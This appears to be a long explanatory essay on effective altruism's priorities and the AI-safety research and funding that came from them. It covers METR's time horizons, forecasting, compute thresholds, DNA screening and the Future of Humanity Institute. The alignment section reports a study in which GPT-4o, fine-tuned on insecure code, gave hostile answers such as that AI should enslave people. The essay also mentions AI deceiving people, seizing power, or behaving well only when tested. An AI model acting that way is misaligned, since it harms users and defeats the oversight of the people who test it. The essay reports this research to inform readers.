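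A model's reports about its feelings are weak evidence, because training shapes what it says. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies that sell artificial companions to want them to seem to have feelings, and companies that sell AI labour to want systems that deny having interests or say they enjoy serving. Anthropic's measures to protect its models have required little sacrifice so far. The decision would be harder if protecting an AI meant giving up a profitable use or a method of controlling it.

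Human safety and AI welfare could then conflict. Giving AI systems property and political rights might speed up the loss of human influence, and a rule of one vote for each copy would let whichever system copied itself fastest win elections. But an AI that could pursue its goals openly might have less reason to deceive people or seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the worst outcome to factory farming, in which people have bred billions of chickens to grow quickly, with little regard for their welfare. A perfectly obedient AI might be safe for people while its own welfare was similarly neglected.

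### How much would a mediocre future lose?

Humanity could avoid extinction and still have a future much worse than it could have been. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tries to compare these two losses by multiplying the chance of surviving this century, *S*, by how good the future would be if we survive, *F*, where the best feasible future counts as 1. He supposes that *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, which gives the future an expected value of 0.08.

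Removing the whole risk would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Leaving the risk alone but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72. The second gain is 36 times the first. Merely raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk. (The 20% risk covers any future worth almost nothing, including one in which AI permanently disempowers humanity, as well as extinction.)

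In general, the second gain divided by the first is *S*(1 − *F*)/*F*(1 − *S*). Most of the rows below come from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement by MacAskill and Philip Trammell. The last row applies the formula to the view that a peaceful and prosperous world would already be nearly as good as possible.

| Chance of survival (*S*) | Quality of the future if humanity survives (*F*) | Gain from perfecting the future, relative to removing the risk |
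|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 |

The result depends heavily on how low *F* is. MacAskill thinks a wonderful society could still fall far short of the best, perhaps because it mistreated digital minds or made poor use of resources in space. The result also depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten parts and humanity gets each one 80% right. If their values multiply, the future is only 11% as good as possible, but if they average, it is 80% as good. People who doubt that additional happy lives make the world better will also see much less loss in leaving the galaxy empty.

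The model assumes that the future is good on average if humanity survives. Some readers objected that survival could be worse than extinction, for example if it involved enormous suffering. MacAskill allows that preventing such suffering might be the top priority for someone with different values. And if humanity faces a high risk in every later century, as in Thorstad's model, both gains shrink in proportion. The ratio between them is still 36, but they may no longer be larger than the gains from helping people now.

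MacAskill and Trammell also point out that the chance of survival and the quality of the future may be related. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future 19% as good as possible, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future 1% as good as possible. The averages are still a 20% risk and a 10% quality. But 95% of the catastrophes to prevent would be in the badly run world, so preventing one would save a future that is, on average, only 1.9% as good as possible.

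None of these ratios accounts for how hard the work is. MacAskill calls this the strongest objection to his view. Most people badly want to avoid dying, and MacAskill and Trammell calculate that Americans would in principle pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1-percentage-point risk of everyone in the country being killed. Hardly anyone cares how people will divide up the stars, which makes the subject neglected but also makes governments hard to persuade. MacAskill and Trammell guess that improving the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, and they treat these differences as roughly cancelling out.

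That would leave the difference in scale, which they estimate at a factor of about 100. But if the work is 10 times more neglected and 100 times less tractable, the advantage falls to a factor of 10. Applied to the first row of the table, the same guesses would make work on survival about five times as valuable. MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that the two are of comparable priority, and such guesses can't support a much stronger conclusion.

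The idea has gained attention in the movement. The EA Forum held a Better Futures Highlight Week in April 2026, for which MacAskill reposted the supplement. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wrote in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* that the original series had dramatically changed his mind about what was best to do. He now works for Forethought, so his enthusiasm is not independent evidence for the argument.

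### Is planning the future a bid for control?

If people do not know which future is best, they could postpone the decision. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then spend a long period working out what is worth doing before committing itself. He suggested centuries or more for this "long reflection", and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. Advanced AI might shorten it by doing much of the thinking, but the AI's designers could then influence the conclusions.

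Critics think the long reflection, which was meant to prevent lock-in, would itself require a kind of lock-in. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) that preventing nearly all irreversible change for centuries would make the world unlike any that people know. Some authority would have to stop anyone from settling space or altering human nature too early, and it might never give up its power. Felix Stocker made a related argument in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020). To end nearly all existential risk, humanity would probably have to make irreversible decisions about world government, space and human enhancement, which the long reflection was supposed to postpone. The EA Forum's entry on the *Long reflection* also includes this criticism.

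Other critics think longtermists have already decided what future to aim for. The philosopher Émile Torres accused them of being committed to transhumanism and settling space. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* replies that Bostrom finds such a future desirable but that Ord's long reflection leaves the choice open. MacAskill gives a similar answer about his own work in *Introducing Better Futures*, where he writes that people should act as if they had "almost no idea" what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake.

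Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society could find its own way to a very good future. In that state, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many options would remain open, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. The paper argues that some positive vision is necessary because companies are racing to build superintelligence, almost nobody has said what should come afterwards, and refusing to plan would leave the result to whoever won the race.

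This is a good reply to the charge that MacAskill wants to impose a finished utopia, but a weaker one to Hanson, because somebody still has to keep the options open and stop the people who want to close them. The proposal also favours some values over others. Someone who believes that a religion has already revealed how everyone should live may not want many moral views to flourish, and may see no reason to wait. MacAskill's conditions do not settle who would judge that humanity had reflected enough, or how everyone else could overrule them.

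## What research came out of these questions, and what has it found?

Effective altruists and people close to them turned these questions into research on aligning, measuring, forecasting and governing AI, preventing engineered pandemics, and estimating the risk of extinction. They started some of this work and funded some that others had begun. The results are firmest where researchers could count or test something.

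### Aligning AI, from proofs to experiments

Before anyone tried to give a machine good goals, MIRI wanted to know how it could reason reliably. In a 2014 agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein listed gaps in the mathematics of such reasoning, including one about uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but no real machine does, and a machine may have to estimate the result of a calculation it has no time to finish.

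MIRI's best-known result is "Logical Induction" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, who treated probabilities as prices in a market. For example, a ticket might pay a dollar if some uncalculated digit of pi is a 7, so a price of 10 cents would mean a probability of 10%. They required that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. They proved that a program can set prices this way and that its probabilities eventually become consistent. But the program is far too slow to use, and the proof puts no limit on how long the prices take to become good. In 2020 MIRI judged that a line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. It later turned to campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development.

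Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, with money from Open Philanthropy. He thought a machine should pursue people's preferences while remaining unsure what they are. Suppose a robot is 60% sure that its owner wants some old papers thrown away. Throwing them away is worth 1 if the robot is right and −10 if it is wrong, so throwing them away without asking is worth −3.4 on average. If asking lowers the value by 0.1, asking first is worth 0.5 on average. A robot whose fixed goal was tidiness would have no reason to ask.

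Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out the mathematics of such situations in 2016. They proved that a robot can learn more from a demonstration meant to teach than from watching a person do the task as well as possible. The method requires a good model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. If someone acts on impulse and the robot treats the action as a considered choice, it will learn the wrong preference.

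The same year, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Amodei and Christiano, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They used the example of a cleaning robot to describe five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up dirt because it is rewarded for seeing none. The other three problems were how people can supervise work they seldom have time to check, how a robot can experiment without doing damage, and how it should behave in a place unlike the one where it learned. Researchers could study all five with existing machines, and computer scientists outside the movement were already working on some of them.

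Later experiments used language models. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans (a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute) and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding requests answered with insecure code and no mention of the security flaws. They then asked the model about other subjects. It gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave people, about 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when they trained the model on the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

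This supports MIRI's warning that engineers don't choose everything a model learns to pursue. But researchers at OpenAI also studied the effect and found that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse it. That is encouraging evidence about faults that people can see, but weaker evidence about a model that behaves well whenever anyone tests it.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, split off from another AI safety group in 2023. Its staff wanted to know how close AI was to carrying out long and possibly dangerous projects on its own. They measured this by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

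Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. In one that takes a person three seconds, the model picks out which of four files is a certain type of program. In another, which takes eight hours, it has to make a piece of financial software run 30 times faster. They used over 800 timed attempts by professionals, lasting 2,529 hours in all, and ran each model about eight times on each task. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* the length of a task, the curve gives the odds of success as:

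(*h*/*t*)^*β*

The number *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The first row below comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the others come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

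| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for it, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. METR had already added longer tasks in January, but METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 long tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still carried that notice in August.

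A 50% chance of success is also too low for most work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that a model may have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by the model's horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 10 minutes. But METR's repeated runs don't fit a constant failure rate well. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, and that a model's failures are not just due to chance.

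The horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. In a test by Kwa and colleagues using some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results matched the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon would equal 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of an experienced employee's work.

Figures from inside OpenAI are closer to the shorter estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that real work is messier than METR's tasks and that AI is improving at it more slowly. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also objects to the tasks, and says that METR timed a small and biased sample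 of people.

Outside analysts have found the trend more robust than the individual horizons. The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error could change a single horizon by a factor of 2.3. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

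In July 2026, METR tried another measure, comparing what people and AI agents spend to speed up the training of a small language model (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents were cheaper only for budgets below $3,300 at best, and some models made no real progress.

On 20 November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress was still exponential on some abilities, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

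Two weeks earlier, METR had reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. Its main result was that scores on a broad index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the explanation. METR takes no payment from AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it depends on them for access and free use of their models.

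### Forecasting from brains and from trends

Before anyone had such measurements, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. In a 2020 draft report, she estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared computers with brains in the 1980s, but Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a probability.

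The simplest anchor is one human childhood and youth. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does 10²⁴ in about 30 years, or a billion seconds. The largest anchor is everything that nervous systems have computed during evolution, which she put at around 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much data artificial neural networks need. She combined these with forecasts of chip prices, better algorithms and how much people would be willing to spend, and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

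The choice of anchor matters because the highest and lowest differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, falling prices alone would take about 140 years to make up the difference. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers work so differently that the amount of computation one needs tells us almost nothing about how much the other needs. With Cotra's method, readers who disagree can at least see which assumption to change.

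Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022, collects data on the inputs to AI development. In 2024 its researchers and colleagues at MIT studied more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the computing power needed would fall to about an eighth in two years.

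The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, builds on METR's horizons in its forecasts, including the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. One version of its model assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, all later doublings, however many, fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. This result comes from the assumption. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve of this kind. Its later finding of faster progress at Anthropic is some evidence for acceleration, but not for any particular rate. Kokotajlo said in November 2026 that he now expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Cotra, who now works at METR, was similarly alarmed but wanted far more and better evidence. (How well such forecasts have done is a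 separate question.)

### Governing AI through computing power

In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to start a programme on AI governance. His 2018 research agenda divided the subject into three parts: what AI would be able to do and how fast it would improve, how governments and companies would compete or cooperate over it, and what arrangements would be best if people could agree on them. The programme left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI.

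In 2023 GovAI asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible safety practices, and 51 replied. Of those who replied, 98% agreed that leading companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it. The agreement was striking because the companies' own staff took part. But GovAI chose whom to ask, so the survey measured opinion among people already close to the subject.

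GovAI researchers and others also studied computing power as a means of control. Unlike code, advanced chips are physical objects made by a handful of suppliers, and a training run requires thousands of them. Regulators can estimate the computation in a run by multiplying the number of parameters in the model (its adjustable numbers) by the number of pieces of text it learns from, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ above which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risks.

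A fixed threshold becomes less useful as methods improve. If Epoch's estimate holds, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later using about 1.25 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. Models can also improve after training by using more computing power to answer questions. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changeable to support such thresholds. They are still an easy way to choose which models to examine first, as long as regulators revise them and don't assume every model below them is safe.

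### Keeping dangerous biology out of reach

Companies make DNA to order, so biosecurity researchers want them to check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous organism. The effort began outside effective altruism. DNA companies formed a consortium for screening in 2009, and the US government published guidance in 2010. Open Philanthropy later helped pay for better tools and for work on international standards.

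With the FBI's approval, MIT researchers ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers in a test reported in 2024, and 36 sent them. Screening by most of the industry helps little if buyers can go to companies that don't screen, and members of the consortium have an incentive to keep their checks cheap. The US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to rewrite the rules. The European Commission proposed binding rules that December.

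In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror life. Many of life's molecules can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and living things consistently use one of the two. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, and a whole bacterium built from them might be possible in a decade or more. In a 299-page technical report, the scientists concluded that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that it could spread widely among people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody make one unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Open Philanthropy had supported the work, but most signatories were established biologists with no role in effective altruism. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell and stopped.

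Mirror life is an early case of the Collingridge dilemma. No industry depends on mirror bacteria yet, but the best evidence about their danger would come from making them, so the scientists relied on what is known about ordinary infections and immune systems. Stopping now would sacrifice little, because chemists can still make mirror molecules for medicine without making anything that reproduces.

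### The Future of Humanity Institute

Much of this research was done at some stage at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, before effective altruism had a name. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes how its researchers looked for neglected questions, showed that progress was possible and then tried to hand them on to others. In its first years the institute had a director and three paid researchers, who sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. By about 2019 it had around 40 staff. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*.

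One of the clearest results of this research is an upper limit on the risk of natural extinction. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall argued that humans would be unlikely to have survived for at least 200,000 years if that risk were high. If the risk is *μ* a year, the chance of surviving *T* years is roughly *e*^(−*μT*). The chance of surviving 200,000 years is therefore less than one in a million if the annual risk is one in 14,000, and 10% if it is one in 87,000. They concluded that the true annual risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000.

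An obvious objection is that human survival so far may be weak evidence of low risk, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if humans had died out. The three researchers replied that their limits also agree with how long other mammals and early human species lasted, and with how often asteroids and other known hazards strike. The result supports the longtermists' belief that most of the danger comes from people. But it doesn't show how large that danger is, because people haven't lived with nuclear weapons or AI for anything close to 200,000 years.

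Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which opened in 2018, took on more of the philosophy and economics of choosing causes. Greaves, its first director, developed the case for strong longtermism there. Thorstad also worked there while arguing against the usual estimates, so effective altruists were helping to pay for some of the best criticism of their own priorities.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the bureaucracy of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute could not spend a large part of a £13.3 million grant because it couldn't hire. Staff once needed 308 emails to get access to a small grant.

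Sandberg warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased. He admits, as The Decoder notes, that the institute might have survived if it had put more effort into university politics and its relations with the faculty. Many of its researchers had left for other organisations, including GovAI, by the time it closed, so the research continued. But the closure removed a place where people could spend years on a question that no department or funder had asked them to study.

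### What outsiders adopted

The table separates the movement's own projects from those it mainly paid for and from related work that would have existed without it.

| Research | Begun by effective altruists or rationalists | Begun elsewhere with the movement's money, or later expanded with it | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | MIRI's mathematics | Russell's centre at Berkeley | Work on why AI fails in unfamiliar conditions |
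| Testing | METR's time horizons | Several university tests of AI agents | AI companies' own tests |
| Forecasting | Cotra's report | Tournaments on existential risk run by Philip Tetlock's colleagues | Moravec's comparison with the brain |
| Governance | GovAI | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | US limits on chip exports to China since 2022 |
| Biosecurity | Bostrom's early work on which technologies to delay | The mirror-life report and newer DNA screening | The DNA companies' consortium |
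| Extinction risk | Global Priorities Institute | Future of Humanity Institute | Nuclear scientists' warnings since the 1940s |

Testing of AI models has spread furthest. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, now called the AI Security Institute, and the United States followed with its own. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude before its release, looking at biology, hacking and software development. The British institute also wrote Inspect, a free program for running such evaluations, which METR adopted for its own tests. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead a scientific report backed by 30 countries, cites the growing length of tasks that AI can complete. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, investors study METR's chart of this trend,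 and AI companies compete over their places on it.

This shows that other people wanted what the researchers produced, but some of those people were not independent of the researchers. Christiano, whose earlier organisation gave rise to METR, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, and Jade Leung, who had worked with Dafoe at Oxford, became a leader of the British one. Investors want to know whether AI will make money, and the chart can help them judge that even if it doesn't measure how dangerous the models are. Governments like computing thresholds partly because they are easy to check.

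Governments can also drop a research-based policy for reasons unrelated to the research. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump cancelled it fifteen months later, although the relation between computing power and danger had not changed.

A result is stronger evidence when outsiders could have found a mistake in it and did not. OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect of training on flawed code, and analysts with no stake in METR's chart confirmed its doubling time but found the individual horizons much less certain. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet check the claim that AI has doubled the company's rate of progress. A test before release can reveal a dangerous ability, but whether that makes a catastrophe less likely depends on what the company or government then does about it.

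## How did money and careers turn the questions into a field?

For most of the 2000s, almost nobody could earn a living by studying the dangers of advanced AI. The Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had only a few paid researchers. By 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, according to Stephen McAleese, who estimated each organisation's staff for an EA Forum post. He put about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and other work. Effective altruists had planned much of this growth, using grants, training, career advice and events to create a research field. They call this field-building.

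### From a ranking to a salary

Effective altruists ranked AI risk highly on their three criteria of importance, tractability and neglectedness. The careers project 80,000 Hours (named after the number of hours in a typical career) then recommended the subject to students and young professionals. It published guides, advised people individually and listed vacancies. Open Philanthropy paid for many of the jobs after Karnofsky changed his mind about AI. It also paid for training, since few universities taught the subject.

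One training programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), pairs beginners with established researchers. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, and MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

People without credentials can also attract attention by writing online. *From paperclips to bombs* describes how LessWrong's moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, and readers then vote posts up or down. Users whose own posts have done well get stronger votes. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, admits people who have earned existing members' trust, and a job in AI alignment is not enough by itself. This system lets a talented student be heard without knowing a professor, but it also gives the most influence to people whose arguments the community already likes.

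As the field grows, it becomes less neglected. McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked in it in 2022. If each 1% rise in effort solves the same share of the problem, one extra person in 2025 achieved only about 36% as much as one extra person in 2022. Advisers therefore had less reason to recommend the work as neglected, though they could still recommend it if they thought the danger had become more likely or the research more productive.

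All these headcounts depend on who is counted. A professor who studies why image-recognition software fails in bad light may be doing useful safety research without having heard of effective altruism.

### Who paid

Open Philanthropy gave more than $270 million for AI safety research between 2016 and 2023, according to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025). That is an average of about $34 million a year. Transformer reports that it gave more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI from January 2024 to late 2025, which is over $100 million a year. The two totals may not cover quite the same kinds of grant, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it. Giving also varied widely from year to year because of large single grants, such as the one to OpenAI in 2017 and the $55 million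 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019.

Taillandier and colleagues also put the grants to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley at $211 million, which is almost certainly a mistake. Open Philanthropy's two main grants to the centre, in 2016 and 2021, came to about $17 million.

AI is a small part of what Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports. It has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. But effective altruists provide a much larger share of the money in AI safety than in global health, where governments and older foundations spend far more. For years, AI safety researchers whom Open Philanthropy turned down had few other places to apply. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund briefly offered an alternative, committing about $160 million across its causes in 2022 before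 FTX collapsed.

This dependence may be ending. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post based on funding data, estimates that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or programmes. It also counts about $268 million that investors put into safety start-ups. The data probably omit a lot of funding, because they include only about $1 million in grants for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), one of the field's most popular subjects.

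### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, studied how this community sustains itself. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning that its members share values and methods of deciding what is true. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the online forums. The student takes a job building language models, reads safety papers in the evenings and eventually realises that the same community is influencing how companies, universities and governments think about AI.

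Ahmed and colleagues identify four practices that built the field. Forums and career advice bring people in and teach them the community's ideas. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive make the work seem urgent. Research papers turn a general worry into specific problems that people can work on. Prize competitions pay outsiders to think about the community's questions. In 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for essays that would change its forecasts about AI, though FTX failed before anyone won. The practices support each other. A forecast can persuade a student to change careers, for instance, and the student may then write papers that influence the next forecast.

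The study describes one community qualitatively and deliberately covers little about parallel ones, so it cannot show whether AI safety is more close-knit than other young fields. Climate scientists and cancer researchers also have conferences, prizes and shared assumptions. A community can recruit people effectively to work on a real danger, so we cannot judge whether its beliefs are true from how they spread.

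Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she began the work because Bankman-Fried's money was about to strengthen a group she had noticed as a graduate student at Berkeley. Some computer science professors had used Future Fund grants to take a semester off teaching, and saw them as ordinary grants. She said she had also seen forum posts suggesting that people play down a project's connection to effective altruism. When a philosopher asked her whether the field had rules about disclosing funding, like those for research funded by tobacco companies, she answered that people in the field tended to do the opposite. Disclosure would be an easy remedy that would let readers judge a result with the funder in mind, whatever they think of effective altruism.

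The study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. The issue's editors told Hendrix that several of the papers had been hard to publish, partly because earlier reviewers found them too negative or too general about the people they described. The contributors then reviewed each other's work. The editors had a reasonable case that ordinary computing venues discouraged such criticism, but AI safety researchers give a similar reason for relying on sympathetic readers.

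### Self-taught evaluators

Unlike the Princeton study, the study by Taillandier and two colleagues included a comparison. Each of the three had separately studied a subject that effective altruists fund, and they combined their material and did more interviews.

| Subject | Original study | Original interviews | Added interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected tropical diseases | The history of policy on them, 2013–2017 | 55 | 5 |
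| Cultured meat, grown from animal cells | Its scientists, funders and supporters, 2010–2023 | 76 | 20 |
| AI safety | The history of transhumanism since the 1970s, 2016–2021 | 46 | 15 |

In all three subjects, effective altruists made their own rankings and preferred them to those of specialists. Max Dalton, later director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, assessed research on tropical diseases after a degree in philosophy, politics and economics. Health campaigners had introduced the label "neglected" to distinguish diseases like leprosy from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. Dalton grouped them all together because even the three better-known diseases receive little money compared with other diseases. His method made it possible to compare malaria nets with deworming pills, but it replaced the judgment of people in the field with his own.

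Cultured meat offered much less to measure. Animal Charity Evaluators, which began within the movement, called its own cost-effectiveness estimate for one charity "too speculative" but still gave the charity a high rating. It thought affordable cultured meat might be 10 to 70 years away, while one advocacy group had projected about a decade. Some scientists and founders were glad of the money but annoyed by the advice. One complained of non-experts "making some little, tiny equation" to justify their spending.

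AI safety relied even more on judgment about the distant future. A computer science student told the researchers that the arguments for AI safety had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. Thinking about the moral importance of future people won him over. A professor said that perhaps he ought to work on AI safety, but that he would lose his funding and could not support as many students.

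Taillandier and colleagues conclude that the three criteria look rigid but leave plenty of room for the preferences and intuitions of people who taught themselves the subject. Many of the effective altruists they interviewed agreed. One said that "everybody is self-taught", and another called large expected values "kind of like magic numbers".

The interviews are limited as evidence. The AI material came from a project on transhumanism, so it probably includes more transhumanists than a random sample of safety researchers would. Most of those interviews also took place before ChatGPT drew many people into the field by other routes. And even if a ranking of causes contains personal judgment, specialists would not necessarily have ranked them better.

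In 2009 Giving What We Can based its estimate for deworming on figures from the Disease Control Priorities Project, a large expert study. In September 2011 GiveWell reported five errors in those figures. Correcting them raised the estimated cost of a year of healthy life from $3.41 to about $326. (Taillandier and colleagues credit the medical research charity Cochrane with the discovery.) Self-taught outsiders found a nearly hundredfold mistake that the specialists had missed. They could do so because they had the specialists' spreadsheet to check and the calculation had a right answer. Nobody has a comparable spreadsheet for the chance that a grant will prevent an AI catastrophe, so a self-taught evaluator's mistake there could go unnoticed for much longer.

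### Jobs in government

Some of the people this system trained went into government. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed fellows in US federal departments and on congressional committee staffs, and that Open Philanthropy funded their salaries. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist charities spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, but he gave no source.

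Such placements date back to at least 1973, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science began sending scientists to work in Congress. Horizon's program differs because its funder had already decided which technological dangers mattered most. A fellow in a senator's office can suggest witnesses, draft questions and explain technical terms, but outsiders can't easily tell whether any law would have been different without a fellow's work.

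In Britain the connection was easier to see. The government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million to spend, and described it as a "start-up inside government". Its first progress report, that September, named four outside partners. They included ARC Evals, which became METR, and the Center for AI Safety, both of which had received money from Open Philanthropy. Paul Christiano sat on the advisory board, but so did the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser and a former head of Britain's medical royal colleges. Ministers wanted people who could test advanced models within months, and hardly anyone outside the companies and this small field had tried. Years of grants had made these people available just when a government was looking for them. (Whether donors should have this kind of influence is a separate question.)

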